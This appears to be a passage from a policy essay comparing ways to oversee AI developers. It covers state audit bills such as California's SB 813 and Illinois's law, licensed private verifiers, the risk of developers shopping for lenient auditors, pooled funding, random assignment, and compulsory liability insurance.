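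SB 813, as amended on June 16, 2026, would have started with the standards by creating a seven-member state commission to write them. Minimum standards would have covered what state law already requires, and advanced standards would have recognized systems that go well beyond it. The commission would also have written the criteria for becoming an IVO, and a state agency would have approved the auditors that met them. The bill could take effect only if AB 1405 also passed, and on July 1 AB 1405 was still in a Senate committee.

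The California Chamber of Commerce had signed the letter about missing standards, but it opposed SB 813 unless lawmakers amended it. It argued that seven people could not know enough about medicine, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI, and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts. The objection is reasonable, although those bodies can take years to agree. The committee's analysis suggested letting working groups draft the individual standards.

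Accounts of SB 813 differ on what developers would gain from passing an audit, because the bill changed. An earlier version, described by AI Frontiers, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits over harm. Under the amendments proposed for the July hearing, an audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A jury could hear that a chatbot had passed and still find its developer at fault. AI Frontiers reports that SB 813 failed in that session.

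The EU passed its rules for high-risk AI before the technical standards companies need to comply were ready. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those rules until standards and other support were available, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

Illinois's approach has the advantage of a fixed date. Auditors know that several large companies will need them in 2028, so they have about 18 months from the signing of the law to prepare. The risk is that the audits will be poor, as many early ones were in New York City. Auditors appeared there once the law required them, but the city did little to improve their audits.

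### The case for licensed competitors

Supporters of IVOs think private verifiers can develop better tests than a government agency could. AI Frontiers traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets" in which AI developers must buy oversight from private regulators. The government licenses the regulators and holds them responsible for results, but lets them choose their methods.

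*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer could choose a private body to check whether it takes more care than the law normally demands. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. The government could authorize several of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

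Ball argues that detailed government rules go out of date quickly. Some earlier rules identified powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them. Developers then found that further training could greatly improve a model's reasoning, and according to Ball, some clearly advanced models fell outside the rules. A private verifier could change its tests the following month, while a legislature might need a year or more to respond. If several verifiers tried different methods, governments could also compare the results instead of relying on one approach.

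Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned the idea into model legislation and sponsored SB 813. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that one organization should build a system, another should test it and a third should set the standard. It also says verifiers should examine the models rather than just check whether developers did what they said. An audit could satisfy the Illinois law without examining the models.

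This kind of competition might spread good methods, but IVOs would not necessarily adopt the same ones, since each could keep its test items and harness to itself. It would be most useful for the government to standardize outcomes, such as how often a model may give serious help with a weapon under a defined level of attack. Fathom also favors outcome standards, arguing that they establish what "safe enough" means.

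### Developers choosing their own referees

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically pick and pay the IVOs that certify them. This creates the same conflict of interest as in bond ratings and vehicle inspections, and legal protection could make it worse.

In the model by Lerner and Tirole, skeptical buyers limit how lenient an evaluator can be, because they ignore a certificate that everyone gets. But a certificate that brings legal protection has value even if no customer believes it. Suppose the government licenses three IVOs whose pass marks are 50, 60 and 80 out of 100, and all three certificates give the same protection in court. A developer that mainly wants the protection will choose the IVO with the pass mark of 50. The other two will lose business unless they lower their marks or find customers who value a stricter test. The lowest pass mark the government will license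 then becomes the real standard.

Ball says the proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. One possible safeguard would be to cancel the protection of every developer certified by an IVO that loses its license. Developers would then have a reason to avoid IVOs that seemed likely to lose their licenses. The threat would work only if the government could spot lenient IVOs and was willing to revoke their licenses, even when that exposed several large companies to lawsuits at once.

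Making the reward for passing smaller would also help. Under Connecticut's certificates and the July version of SB 813, a court can consider a pass without treating it as decisive. A developer gains less from a lenient certificate if the victim's lawyer can show the jury how easy the test was. But a smaller reward attracts fewer developers to a voluntary scheme.

Fathom, the bill's sponsor, concedes part of the objection. It says a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than compulsory checks for catastrophic risks, and it leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many. The concession is significant because the IVO debate has centered on frontier models, where catastrophic risks are the main concern. Fathom also criticizes OpenAI's proposal for letting developers hire their own auditors without requiring those auditors to have a government license.

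### Random assignment, pooled money and licenses

Assigning auditors at random was one of four changes that together made pollution reports more accurate in Gujarat. Frontier AI has too few evaluators for random assignment to work well, but there may be enough for ordinary business systems. If Connecticut approved five independent verification organizations that could all test customer-service chatbots, random assignment would stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

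Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. Anthropic has proposed this as an alternative to government funding, so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. The agency that administers Illinois's law can already divide its own costs among the large frontier developers, and the same mechanism could collect money for the fund. If ten developers each needed a $1 million audit and the fund also paid to repeat two of the audits, the total would be $12 million, or $1.2 million per developer if split equally.

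Pooling the money does little good if developers still pick their auditors, because a lenient firm would then earn money from the fund by pleasing developers. The fund or a regulator would need to choose the auditor. Auditors would also need a legal right of access to the models, or a developer could punish a strict auditor by withholding them.

Licensing keeps out incompetent firms and lets the government remove bad ones. Under the June federal draft, the licensing center could suspend or revoke an IVO's license, set rules on conflicts of interest and review audit results. Its oversight would depend on how well it reviewed those results. New York City's officials missed most of the potential problems in published tables of hiring statistics, which are much simpler than an audit of a frontier model. A technical agency would probably do better, but it should show this by rechecking some of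 the models, as the colleges in Gujarat rechecked the chimneys.

A government also has to decide how many licenses to issue. With fewer IVOs, each has more future income to lose from a scandal, and developers have fewer options when looking for a lenient one. But a small group can charge more, and the government may hesitate to revoke a license if nobody else could take over the work.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

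AI Frontiers proposes replacing certification paid for by developers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money, so it has an incentive to test carefully or hire someone who will. Fire insurers had the same incentive when they helped start Underwriters Laboratories.

How much an insurer will spend on testing depends on how much it could lose. Suppose a $1 million evaluation would reduce the yearly chance of a major accident from 3% to 2%. If the policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer saves an average of $500,000 a year in claims and will skip the evaluation. If the limit is $500 million, the insurer saves $5 million and should insist on it. But if the accident would cause $5 billion in damage, even the insurer with the larger policy would bear only a tenth of the loss, so its financial incentive to prevent the accident is a tenth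 of society's.

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The worst cases could cost far more than any insurer would cover.

Cyber insurance has existed for longer than AI insurance, so there is more evidence on whether it improves safety. For years, insurers relied heavily on questionnaires that customers filled in about their own security. In a 2021 study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British research body, MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan concluded that cyber insurance had not lived up to hopes that it would improve security.

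Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, caused heavy losses around 2020. Insurers responded by raising prices and increasingly requiring protections such as a second login step. Insurers can therefore make safety measures common, but they needed many costly claims to learn which measures mattered. AI insurers have few claims to learn from, and waiting for a series of AI catastrophes to provide more would be far too harmful.

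Cyber insurers also protected themselves by covering less. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, told its members to exclude certain state-backed cyberattacks from standard cyber policies starting in 2023. An insurer that excludes the largest risks no longer has a reason to test for them.

Some insurers are already moving to exclude AI from their policies. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording used by many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers often remove a new risk from general policies and later sell separate cover for it, as they did with hacking, so these steps do not prove that AI is uninsurable. Specialists such as Armilla already sell AI insurance.

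If no insurer offered enough cover at a price developers could pay, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban unless the government or an industry fund took on the largest losses. American nuclear plants have a system like this. Each plant buys private insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers. A similar fund for AI would give developers a shared interest in catching a careless rival, but each would bear only part of the cost of its own mistakes.

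Insurance looks most promising for ordinary business systems, whose failures are frequent enough to price and small enough to cover. Within a few years, an insurer could learn whether AI agents that handle refunds paid less to impostors if they had passed a particular test than those that failed it. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, the insurer would have no such record, so a public body would have to choose the evaluator and recheck its work.
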